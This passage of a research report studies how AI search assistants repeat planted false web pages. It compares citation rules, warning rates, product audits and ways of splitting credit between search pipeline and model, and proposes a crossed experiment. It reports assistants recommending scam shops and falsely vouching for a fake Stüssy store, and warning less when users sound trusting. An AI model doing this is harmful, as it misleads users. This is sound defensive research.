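The date of an experiment matters even when the model and type of harness are the same. Dong and colleagues' separate experiments with GPT-4.1 mini and tool calling gave success rates of 77.8%, 74.6% and 66.6%. Changes in the live search results may explain some of this variation, so the effect of a setting should be measured by comparing runs that used the same stored results.

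For each answer, the log should contain the queries, the results returned, the pages opened and the exact text that entered the context. It should also record what any filter removed and what any checking step changed. A tester with this record, which Bi and colleagues kept, can report how often the model adopts the planted claim, both as a share of all questions and as a share of the questions where the model saw the claim. A new harness that lowers only the first share is keeping the claim away from the model. If the second share falls, the model is responding differently to what it reads.

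## What citations and warnings add

An assistant that has read a planted page can still tell the user where a claim came from and how little supports it. A citation policy can require a source for each claim, restrict which sources the assistant may cite, show the source to the user, and make the model warn the user when a claim has little support. The table shows what each of these four rules would do in a data void where the planted page is the only page on the topic.

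| Rule | What happens to the planted claim | Does it prevent adoption? |
|---|---|---|
| Cite a source for each claim | The planted page counts as a source | No |
| Cite only approved sources | The answer can't link to the page but may still repeat the claim | Only if the rule also keeps the page out of the context |
| Show the source | The user can see the address and open the page | No, it only makes the source visible |
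| Say when support is thin | The answer repeats the claim with a warning, or drops it | Yes, if the model follows the rule |

Requiring a source helps keep the model from filling gaps from memory, but it does nothing against Germain's hot dog article, which the model could cite like any other page. In a data void, the requirement may even help a planted page, since the model has nothing else to cite.

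Restricting citations can hide the problem. Guerra and colleagues found five answers, all from Gemini, that used a planted page's content without linking to it. If a developer banned links to a site but still let the model read it, more answers might do the same. A tester who counted links would then record an improvement even though the false claim still reached users.

### Citing a page without repeating its details

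Liu and colleagues checked each answer in their publishing experiment for a link to one of their articles and, separately, for a marker from the articles, such as an invented name or figure. The table gives the results for the invented engineering concept from the day each assistant first cited an article. It omits the two assistants that never cited one.

| Assistant | Answers | Cited an article | Contained a marker |
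|---|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao | 5 | 100% | 0% |
| Grok | 32 | 93.7% | 53.3% |
| Doubao | 35 | 85.7% | 65.7% |
| Kimi | 20 | 65.0% | 50.0% |
| Wenxin | 25 | 64.0% | 48.0% |
| Google AI | 33 | 45.5% | 6.1% |
| Perplexity | 35 | 37.1% | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 20 | 35.0% | 10.0% |

Perplexity's search finds the page and its answer links to it, but the answer doesn't repeat the page's claims. A skeptical model could explain this, but so could several other things.

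An answer can accept a page's main claim without including a marker, because markers are details. Perplexity could have described the concept as real and left out the invented statistics. Liu and colleagues also didn't count a paraphrase as a marker if they couldn't agree on it.

The model may also never have read the details. If the search tool passed on only a title and a short extract, the missing markers would be due to the pipeline.

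The number of links matters too. In the same researchers' earlier survey of 120 questions, Grok gave 52 citations per question, while Google AI and Perplexity gave about ten. An assistant that links to most of what it finds will often cite a planted page, regardless of how its model evaluates the content.

The gap also varies widely for a single assistant. Doubao cited the articles on the invented keyboard in 25.7% of answers and repeated a marker in 2.9%, a far larger relative gap than for the engineering concept. Doubao's model is unlikely to be much better at rejecting claims about a made-up keyboard than about a made-up engineering protocol. A question about which keyboard to buy may have given it fewer opportunities to repeat the articles' details.

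The gap nearly disappeared in the follow-up with ten more invented topics. Across all ten assistants, 32.4% of answers cited a post and 28.8% contained a marker. If the gap in the first experiment had come mainly from the models' general skepticism, it should have persisted.

Some of the rates are also uncertain. Perplexity's zero out of 35 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%, and Yuanbao's zero out of five is compatible with a true rate above 40%.

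Markers can also overstate adoption, since an answer may repeat an invented figure only to question it. To detect skepticism, a tester has to check how each answer treats the page's main claim and confirm from the log that the model received that claim. Disputing a claim it received shows skepticism, but a model could leave the claim out of its answer for many reasons.

### How often answers carry a warning

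Guerra and colleagues looked for warnings in the 149 answers that cited or used their planted pages. They counted any nearby expression of doubt as a warning, from "unverified" to a remark that mainstream outlets did not confirm the claim. They used ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) to sort the answers, and one of them checked the results.

| Product | Neutral question | Excited question | Skeptical question | All |
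|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1 of 18 | 4 of 21 | 5 of 17 | 10 of 56 (18%) |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 3 of 14 | 5 of 18 | 7 of 13 | 15 of 45 (33%) |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 4 of 18 | 5 of 16 | 6 of 14 | 15 of 48 (31%) |
| All three | 8 of 50 (16%) | 14 of 55 (25%) | 18 of 44 (41%) | 40 of 149 (26.8%) |

Each invented claim had only one page behind it, so a warning would have been justified in all 149 answers.

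Skeptical questions raised the warning rate, and the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers collected 168 answers for each tone, including those in which the planted page never appeared. Planted content appeared without a warning in 42 answers to neutral questions (25%) and 26 answers to skeptical ones (15%). Most of that drop came from the extra warnings, because the skeptical tone did little to keep the page out of the answers.

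The pages and the lack of other sources were the same for every tone. The models therefore seem to have based their warnings partly on how doubtful the user sounded, although the tone may also have changed what they searched for. This is the opposite of what would be safest, since users who already have doubts need the warning least.

The differences between products don't show which model is most careful. Gemini's answers, for example, may have lacked warnings because of what its search returned alongside the planted page.

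Warnings may not help readers much either. Guerra and colleagues cite earlier research in which generic warnings gave limited protection, partly because people get used to them. They would like assistants to flag claims with little support, but point out that legitimate minority views and niche subjects can also have few sources. Readers would soon stop paying attention to a warning that appeared on every obscure topic.

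The pipeline could supply some of these warnings without relying on the model to detect a problem. Liu and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, telling users when an answer's citations are unusually recent or come mostly from sites where anyone can easily post.

### Whether cited pages support the claims

The rule that every claim needs a source works only if the source supports the claim. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), the Washington University study that NPR cited, is a large test of whether cited sources do so. The researchers entered 55,393 trending searches into Google between March 13 and April 21, 2026, and received 7,583 AI Overviews. They used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, to split the Overviews into 98,020 factual claims and compare each with the text of the cited pages.

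| Result | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| The pages clearly support the claim | 84.6% |
| The pages support it in broader terms | 4.4% |
| The pages don't mention it | 7.0% |
| A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| The cited pages conflict with each other | 1.4% |

The last three groups make up the 11.0% that the researchers call inconsistent. In one example, an Overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, but according to a cited page, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

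The 11.0% is probably too high, even though human reviewers agreed with the model's label in 98 of 100 sampled cases. The researchers did not collect pages from social media and video sites, so they could not count any support those pages gave. If such pages supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the figure would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also caused false alarms, because the cited pages had changed by the time the researchers saved them.

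Oumi, an AI company, reported that about half of AI Overviews contained facts that their sources did not support. This sounds much worse than the result from Xu and colleagues because Oumi counted whole Overviews rather than individual claims. The two studies are closer when compared by Overview. Xu and colleagues extracted about 13 claims from each Overview on average, and 58% of the Overviews they checked had at least one inconsistent claim.

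According to TechRepublic's *Google AI Overviews*, Oumi ran 4,326 searches using a standard set of factual questions. With Gemini 3, 91% of the answers were accurate, but the sources did not support 56% of the accurate ones. The lack of a supporting source is therefore a poor sign that a claim is false. TechSpot notes that Oumi graded the answers with AI tools, and that Google called the test flawed because it did not reflect how people search.

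Neither study measures resistance to planted content. An Overview that copied a planted page word for word would get a perfect score for support, because its source would back every claim.

The Washington University results also show that choosing better sources and representing them accurately are separate problems. The sites Overviews cited had higher credibility ratings than the other results on the same page (0.73 against 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1), and a smaller share of the links went to social media and other user-generated content (14% against 41%). But the correlation between a source's credibility and its support for the claims was only about 0.045, where 0 means no linear relationship. Restricting citations to reputable sites could therefore keep out many planted pages without much changing the rate of unsupported claims.

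Older results for other products were far worse. Fortune (2025) reported a test by Columbia University's Tow Center that gave eight AI search products excerpts from news articles and asked them to identify the article, publisher, date and web address. Together they answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. The test measured how well the products could trace a quotation, and their makers have since replaced most of the models, so the results are weak evidence about current assistants.

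### What users do with citations

Showing the source can help only people who look at it. Pew Research Center found that Google users clicked a link inside an AI summary in 1% of their visits to pages with such a summary. At that rate, about ten of every 1,000 people who saw a planted claim with a link would open the page.

Readers who open a cited page might not learn much if the page itself is false. Opening the page can expose an assistant's misreading of a good source, but a false page repeats the same claim, usually with more detail. The web address is more useful in this case, because a reader may notice that the evidence for a champion's title comes from the champion's own website.

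Pew Research Center also found that users ended their browsing session on 26% of pages with a summary, compared with 16% of pages without one. The summaries may not have caused the whole difference, since Google shows them much more often for some kinds of search than for others. In the Washington University data, 64.7% of searches worded as questions produced an Overview, compared with 9.5% of the rest. A randomized field experiment by Agarwal and Sen, which Xu and colleagues describe, provides better evidence. In that experiment, Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38%, and users were no more satisfied with their searches.

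People may also trust an answer more because it has citations, even if they never open them. Guerra and colleagues mention earlier research in which citations increased trust in generated text. Columbia Journalism Review raised a similar concern that the confident tone of AI search tools can make it hard to tell right answers from wrong ones. Together with the low click rate, this suggests that a link to a planted page could make the page's claim more persuasive. Researchers could test this directly by showing people the same false answer with and without the link and asking how much they believed it.

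### The shopping test

In September 2026 Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy products from 151 brands. The company sells brands protection against counterfeits, so it has a commercial interest in finding a problem. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% showed it without comment, and 9% warned against it.

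Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*, reports that Podqi collected 6,795 answers. About 9% contained a risky site, and roughly 5% recommended one. The rate was highest, at 16%, for questions about international delivery and regional stores. In one answer, Perplexity described an unrelated site as the official store of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that its goods were authentic.

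These rates include more than planted content. Podqi counted shops that impersonate brands, which are planted content, but also sellers of suspected counterfeits and abandoned web addresses that a scammer could later take over. The assistants also sometimes made up regional stores, which can happen without any planted page. The overall rate fell from 12% to 7% between two rounds of testing in the same month, so a single round would not have been a reliable measure of any of the products.

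ChatGPT warned about risky sites more often than the others, in 24% of the answers where it showed one. If each assistant gave a third of the answers, the other two together warned in about 3% of theirs. But ChatGPT still showed a risky site without a warning in about 6% of all its answers, compared with at most 4% for Gemini. Gemini's rate was lower because it showed fewer risky sites, though we can't tell from the test whether its search or its model left them out.

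## Dividing the credit between pipeline and model

Much of the public evidence on how AI assistants handle false claims comes from tests of finished products. Two products usually differ in their search system, harness and model, so a difference in their results could come from any of these. Some product tests still offer clues about the cause.

### What product tests can show

For its audit, published in August 2026, NPR worked with NewsGuard on 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them had spread since December 2025. One blamed Ukraine for damage Russian shelling had done to a historic monastery. The researchers wrote two questions about each narrative, a neutral one (did this happen?) and a leading one (why did this happen?). They put all 30 questions to six chatbots with web access (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude) and four search engines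 (Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex). They also analyzed the AI summaries Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo showed above their results.

NPR checked whether each answer began by correcting the claim, accurately analyzed the premise or the sources at any point, and reached the right conclusion. It classed answers that did all three as debunks, those that did none as complete failures, and the rest as muddled. On average, the chatbots debunked about three quarters of the narratives. The summaries as a group debunked more than half. Google's debunked most of the time, Bing's failed to debunk most of the time, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between.

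Ordinary search results left the narratives unchallenged more often than the chatbots did, but less often than the summaries did. A page of search results passed if it had one relevant link that did not repeat the falsehood uncritically, even if the link gave only background. This test was easy to pass, so the chatbots' advantage over search results is more convincing than the summaries' disadvantage.

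Comparing a chatbot with a search summary from the same company can't show whether the model or the harness made the difference. Google makes both Gemini and AI Overviews, and Microsoft makes both Copilot and Bing's summaries. If Copilot debunks a claim that Bing's summary repeats, Bing's index seems unlikely to explain the gap. But the chatbot and the summary may use different models, instructions and numbers of searches, and they may not even receive the same results.

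The two products also didn't answer the same questions. Bing showed a summary for at most 14 of the 30 questions, and Microsoft's software chose which ones. If 8 of 14 summaries had failed, the true failure rate could be from about 29% to 82%. A fairer comparison would use only the questions that both products answered.

NPR found that state-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's answers when it failed to debunk a narrative than when it succeeded. These sources may have misled the model. Another possibility is that reliable outlets had hardly covered some narratives, so the search returned more state-aligned pages and Claude had less to check them against. The citations may also be a result of the error, since a model that has accepted a claim is likely to cite pages that support it. To tell these explanations apart, a tester would need to know which pages Claude read, including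 the ones it didn't cite.

Across the products, AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as the search engines linked to them. Avoiding such sites therefore doesn't seem to explain the chatbots' advantage over search results. The chatbots may have retrieved more fact-checks, processed the pages more critically or already had information about the narratives. Research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others, reported by NPR, found that fact-checking articles can greatly improve a model's answers once the articles enter its training data. A chatbot released after a fact-check appeared could therefore do better even with the same search results.

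The language of the question can affect both the search and the model. When ChatGPT was asked in English how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, it warned that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. When NewsGuard asked about the petition in Mandarin, DeepSeek repeated a false figure from the Mandarin site of Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, and Copilot repeated one from a fake news site. These are different products, so the examples don't measure the effect of language, but they show why a comparison has to keep the language constant.

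A chatbot can also fail to debunk a false claim without adopting it. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones, mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer. The gap therefore mostly reflects refusals on sensitive topics, not a greater tendency to repeat claims from planted pages. In August 2025, NewsGuard found that the share of chatbot answers containing false claims about the news had risen from 18% to 35% in a year. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that during that year companies added web search and also made their chatbots decline fewer questions.

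### A two-by-two example

Suppose a tester pairs each of two search systems with each of two models. The weak search system gives the model a planted page for 60% of questions, and the strong one does so for 10%. The weak model adopts 50% of the planted claims it reads, and the strong model adopts 10%. The table shows the share of all questions on which the assistant adopts the planted claim.

| | Weak model | Strong model |
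|---|---|---|
| Weak search system | 0.60 × 0.50 = 30% | 0.60 × 0.10 = 6% |
| Strong search system | 0.10 × 0.50 = 5% | 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% |

Replacing both the search system and the model lowers adoption from 30% to 1%, an improvement of 29 percentage points. If the developer replaces the search system first, adoption falls from 30% to 5%, so the search system is credited with 25 of the 29 points, or 86%. If the developer replaces the model first, adoption falls to 6%, and replacing the search system then lowers it to 1%. In this order, the search system is credited with 5 points, or 17%.

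The new search system keeps out five of every six planted pages that the old one let through, whether it is added before or after the strong model. It gets less credit when it is added second because the strong model would have rejected most of those pages anyway.

The Shapley value, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, deals with this by averaging a part's contribution over every possible order. With two parts there are only two orders:

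search system: ½ × [(30 − 5) + (6 − 1)] = 15 points

model: ½ × [(30 − 6) + (5 − 1)] = 14 points

The two add up to 29, so the search system gets 52% of the credit and the model 48%. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) proposes the same calculation for sharing a reward among AI agents that work together. The method needs a result for every combination of parts, and each additional part doubles the number of combinations. Two versions each of the ranking, the source filter, the harness and the model would make 16 combinations.

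An average can hide how much the two parts overlap. The new search system alone gives a reduction of 25 points, and the new model alone gives 24. Together they give 29, which is 20 points less than the sum of their separate effects. This difference is the interaction, and it arises because both parts stop many of the same planted claims.

On a logarithmic scale this interaction disappears. The strong search system divides adoption by 6 with either model, and the strong model divides it by 5 with either search system, so together they divide it by 30. Since logarithms turn multiplication into addition, the search system's share is log 6 ÷ log 30, or 53%, whichever improvement is counted first.

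The log scale suits the chain formula because the formula multiplies the steps, but it doesn't work for a rate of zero. In SearchGEO, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended a planted product. On a log scale, going from any positive rate to zero counts as an infinite improvement, so the model would get all the credit even if the search system had already removed 99% of the planted pages.

Researchers can also estimate how much of the variation in results is associated with the pipeline and how much with the model. *SafetyRepro* (2026) divides the variation in safety test scores among the model, the way testers run the test, and their interactions. The last row of this table shows the same kind of division for the four percentages in the example.

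| Method | Search system | Model | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search system replaced first | 86% | 14% | Not separate |
| Search system replaced second | 17% | 83% | Not separate |
| Shapley value | 52% | 48% | Split equally |
| Logarithmic scale | 53% | 47% | None |
| Share of variation | 43% | 38% | 19% |

All five rows describe the same assistants. A claim that the pipeline deserves some percentage of the credit therefore means little without the method.

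The search system's Shapley share also means little without the starting point. If the weak search system had let through planted pages for 20% of questions instead of 60%, the four adoption rates would be 10%, 5%, 2% and 1%. The search system's share would then fall from 52% to 33%, even though the finished assistant would be the same and still have an adoption rate of 1%.

The factors may not simply multiply in practice. If the strong search system removes the crude fakes and leaves the convincing ones, the strong model might adopt 30% of the claims it still sees instead of 10%. The combined rate would then be 3% instead of 1%. Users would see three times as many false claims, but the Shapley shares would still be about 52% and 48%. A tester should therefore publish all four rates, not only the shares.

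### Why the main studies seem to disagree

Guerra and colleagues found in their live test that the choice of website made a large difference and the choice of product made little. Chen and colleagues concluded from SearchGEO that the model matters most. The two findings are compatible because a study can measure the effects only of the parts it varies.

The two-by-two example shows how both could be true of the same assistants. Suppose one researcher tests only the weak model and publishes pages on two websites, which the search finds 60% and 10% of the time. Adoption is 30% for the first website and 5% for the second, and the difference comes entirely from the website. Another researcher puts the planted page into the results every time and compares the two models. Adoption is then 50% with the weak model and 10% with the strong one, and all of the difference is due to the model.

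The "model choice" that Guerra and colleagues describe was also a choice between whole products. Gemini, ChatGPT and Perplexity each came with their own search systems, so assistants with very different models could get similar scores, as A and B did. In SearchGEO, every model started from the same Google results, with the planted pages already included. Because this design removes differences between search systems, the study could not have found that those differences matter.

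The small difference between products in the live test is also partly an effect of averaging. Gemini showed the planted page much more often than ChatGPT when the page was on the established website, and much less often when it was on a new website that the researchers had submitted to Google. Their regression used a single effect for each product across all kinds of hosting, with no term for interactions between product and hosting, so these opposite differences could largely cancel out.

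The live test also counted how often the planted page appeared, while SearchGEO counted recommendations. Models that read the same page might cite it equally often but endorse it at different rates.

Gemini 3 Flash, which was in both studies, was the most vulnerable model in SearchGEO. This supports the earlier explanation that Google's search, rather than the model's skepticism, kept most pages on new websites out of its live answers. The inference is tentative because the two studies used different tasks and because Gemini 3 Flash was among the less vulnerable models in Luo and Chen's test. No similar inference is possible for Claude, which was not in the live test.

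SafeSearch varied both the harness and the model, so its results can be used to estimate how much each contributed. GPT-4.1 mini failed in 90.5% of cases in the fixed workflow and 77.8% with tool calling, while GPT-5 mini failed in 18.9% and 4.9%. Going from the worst combination to the best lowers the failure rate by 85.6 percentage points. The Shapley value, which averages over both orders of changing the model and the harness, gives the model 84% of the credit and the harness 16%. The same calculation on a log scale gives the harness 26%, because tool calling cut GPT-5 mini's failures by almost three quarters. Neither method credits ranking, because the testers always supplied the planted page.

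### Studies that vary the retriever and the model together

*On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* (2023) ran a crossed experiment, testing each of two retrievers, BM25 and the embedding method DPR, with each of two models that answered from the retrieved passages, GPT-3.5 and the older Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD). The researchers added one false document per question to a large collection of Wikipedia text and measured how many of 1,500 questions each combination still answered correctly. The table gives the results for documents written to mislead software rather than people.

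| Combination | Correct before | Correct after | Points lost | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 and FiD | 41.2% | 14.6% | 27 | 65% |
| BM25 and GPT-3.5 | 28.2% | 3.5% | 25 | 87% |
| DPR and FiD | 49.7% | 30.5% | 19 | 39% |
| DPR and GPT-3.5 | 37.1% | 23.7% | 13 | 36% |

DPR with GPT-3.5 lost the fewest points. By the Shapley value, the change of retriever accounts for about 71% of the improvement over BM25 with FiD. With BM25, GPT-3.5 lost two points fewer than FiD but a much larger share of its correct answers (last column), because it had answered fewer questions correctly to begin with.

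In the same experiment on news questions about COVID-19, the retriever gets 119% of the credit and the model gets −19%. The model's share is negative because switching from FiD to GPT-3.5 made the losses larger on average, and the retriever's share exceeds 100% because the better retriever offset this. When the planted documents were ordinary false articles, all four combinations lost between 6 and 8 points on the Wikipedia questions, so neither the retriever nor the model made much difference.

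These shares have other weaknesses. FiD read 100 passages and GPT-3.5 only ten, so changing the model also changed how much text it read. The researchers measured lost accuracy, which also counts wrong answers other than the planted one. Both models are far behind current ones. The experiment is most useful for showing that testing different combinations of pipeline and model is practical, and that the division of credit between them depends on the attack.

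In *SafeRAG*, Liang, Niu and colleagues (2025) separate the stages in another way, by adding planted text to the document collection, to the retrieved passages, or to the passages that remain after filtering. Text in the collection has to get past the retriever, the filter and the model, while text added after filtering has to get past only the model. For example, if planted text succeeded in 40% of cases when added after filtering but in only 10% when added to the collection, the retriever and the filter would together have stopped three quarters of the planted text that would otherwise have succeeded. The test questions come from Chinese news, and the 14 components tested include retrievers, filters and models.

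*RAG Safety*, which tested systems that answer from databases of linked facts, also found that planted facts got past retrieval more easily than past the model. The models tended either to reject the planted answers completely or to let them dominate the response, so an average adoption rate for such systems mostly reflects how often the model is fooled rather than how strongly each planted fact influences it.

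Other crossed studies show how the parts of such a system combine, but not which part resists false claims, because they did not use planted content. Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, combined four retrievers with three models and reworded the questions or added typing errors. On general questions from Google users, changes in the final answers followed changes in retrieval more closely than changes in the model's own performance. On biomedical questions, this was true only for typing errors. When the researchers padded those questions with needless words or made them vaguer, the final answers followed changes in the model's own performance more closely.

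The overlap in the two-by-two example also appears in real systems. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026) measured how much individual techniques improved retrieval. Based on their individual results, three of them should together have produced a 47% gain, but the combined system gained only 17%. Across 17 combinations, the median shortfall was 41% of the predicted gain. A stronger answering model also helped a simple pipeline far more than an elaborate one. These experiments measured ordinary search quality, not resistance to planted pages, but a developer who adds up the published benefits of several defenses could likewise expect far too much protection.

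Some changes have an effect only in combination. *RMIT-ADM+S at the SIGIR 2025 LiveRAG Challenge* (2025) tested 96 versions of the team's system and found that neither the prompt nor the retrieval method had a significant effect alone, but their combination did. Researchers who varied only one at a time might have concluded that neither mattered.

A change to retrieval can also make the model perform worse. Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, kept a small model fixed and raised the number of retrieved passages from two to five. The system found the right source 83.4% of the time, up from 72.6%, but the share of exact answers fell from 45.5% to 36.7%. P(adopted, given in context) could shift similarly when a search system supplies more text, so testers should measure it separately for each search system.

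Researchers who study search agents have begun to test them on fixed document collections. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) provides one because live search services made it hard to isolate the retriever's contribution. Its collection includes documents that support the right answers and others that only look relevant. *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (2026) translated the evidence into other languages and ran several agents with several retrievers. Even with a strong retriever, accuracy fell by about 16 to 23 points. The agents generally searched more, but this did not recover the loss. Likewise, a model that tries to check a planted claim may fail because its search system can't find the page that refutes it.

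### An experiment that could settle the question

To measure how much the model and the search pipeline each help current assistants resist false claims, researchers would have to test each of several models with each of several search systems, planting the same harmless content for all of them. Four models and three search systems would make 12 combinations. Researchers should test every combination with the same harness and invented topics, under four conditions.

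| Condition | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Planted page published, ordinary search | How often the search finds the page and how often the answer adopts the claim |
| Planted page added to the search results | How often the model adopts a claim that it has certainly received |
| No planted page | How often the claim appears in the answer anyway |
| True page on an equally unfamiliar subject | How often the assistant rejects a true claim |

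Existing studies show how to set up these conditions. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), some agents searched unaided, while others first received either a passage that settled the question or a neutral one and could then search as they liked. The neutral passage shows how much of the effect comes from simply adding text. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) tested the same search system with and without a false article at the top of the first results, removing the article after each run so that it couldn't affect the next.

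The published-page condition needs two versions. In one, each model writes its own queries, as it would in a real product. In the other, every model receives the same stored results from a given search system. If a model adopts fewer planted claims and reads fewer planted pages with its own queries than with the stored results, part of its resistance comes from how it searches. That part should be credited to the model, even though it appears as a difference in retrieval.

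With a full log of searches and contexts, the researchers can calculate all three factors of the chain formula for each of the 12 combinations. If a model adopts the claims it reads at about the same rate across search systems, the factors multiply and a log scale is appropriate. If the rate changes, the model and search system interact in a way that no product test could reveal.

Outsiders can do only part of this. They can connect Claude or a GPT model to another search service, as Chen and colleagues did with Google results. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's search tools come with those companies' own models. To test Anthropic's search with a GPT model, outsiders would have to collect the addresses that the tool returns, download the pages and give them to the model, because Anthropic encrypts the text it sends to Claude. The downloaded text might differ from what Claude receives. The companies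 could run the missing combinations much more accurately.

The number of topics matters more than the number of answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two adoption rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each combination needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

independent answers. For rates of 30% and 20%, that is 7.84 × 0.37 ÷ 0.01, or about 290. Almost the same number would distinguish 5% from 1%.

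Answers about the same topic are not independent, however. In the live test by Guerra and colleagues, differences between topics made up 0.366 of the variation that the other factors left unexplained. If researchers ask m questions about each topic, they therefore need 1 + (m − 1) × 0.366 times as many answers as they would with one question per topic. With three questions per topic, they need 1.73 times as many, or about 503 answers on 168 topics for each combination. One question per topic would require fewer answers but more topics, with 290 of each.

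This estimate is rough. The 0.366 describes whether a page appears, not whether the answer adopts its claim, and it comes from a log-odds scale, where results within a topic usually look more alike than they do in plain percentages. Using the same topics for every combination should also make comparisons more precise, since a topic's difficulty then affects all of them. However, detecting a 10-point interaction would take about twice as many topics, because an interaction compares four combinations instead of two.

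The 12 combinations would produce about 16,000 answers, given 168 topics with three questions per topic in each of the two planted conditions and one in each of the other two. The stored-results version would add about 6,000. Chen and colleagues evaluated more than 6,000 cases, so the experiment is large but feasible. Writing the topics would be harder. Guerra and colleagues drafted 90 and kept 56 after checking that they were harmless and that nothing about them existed online. At that rate, researchers would have to draft about 270 to keep 168.
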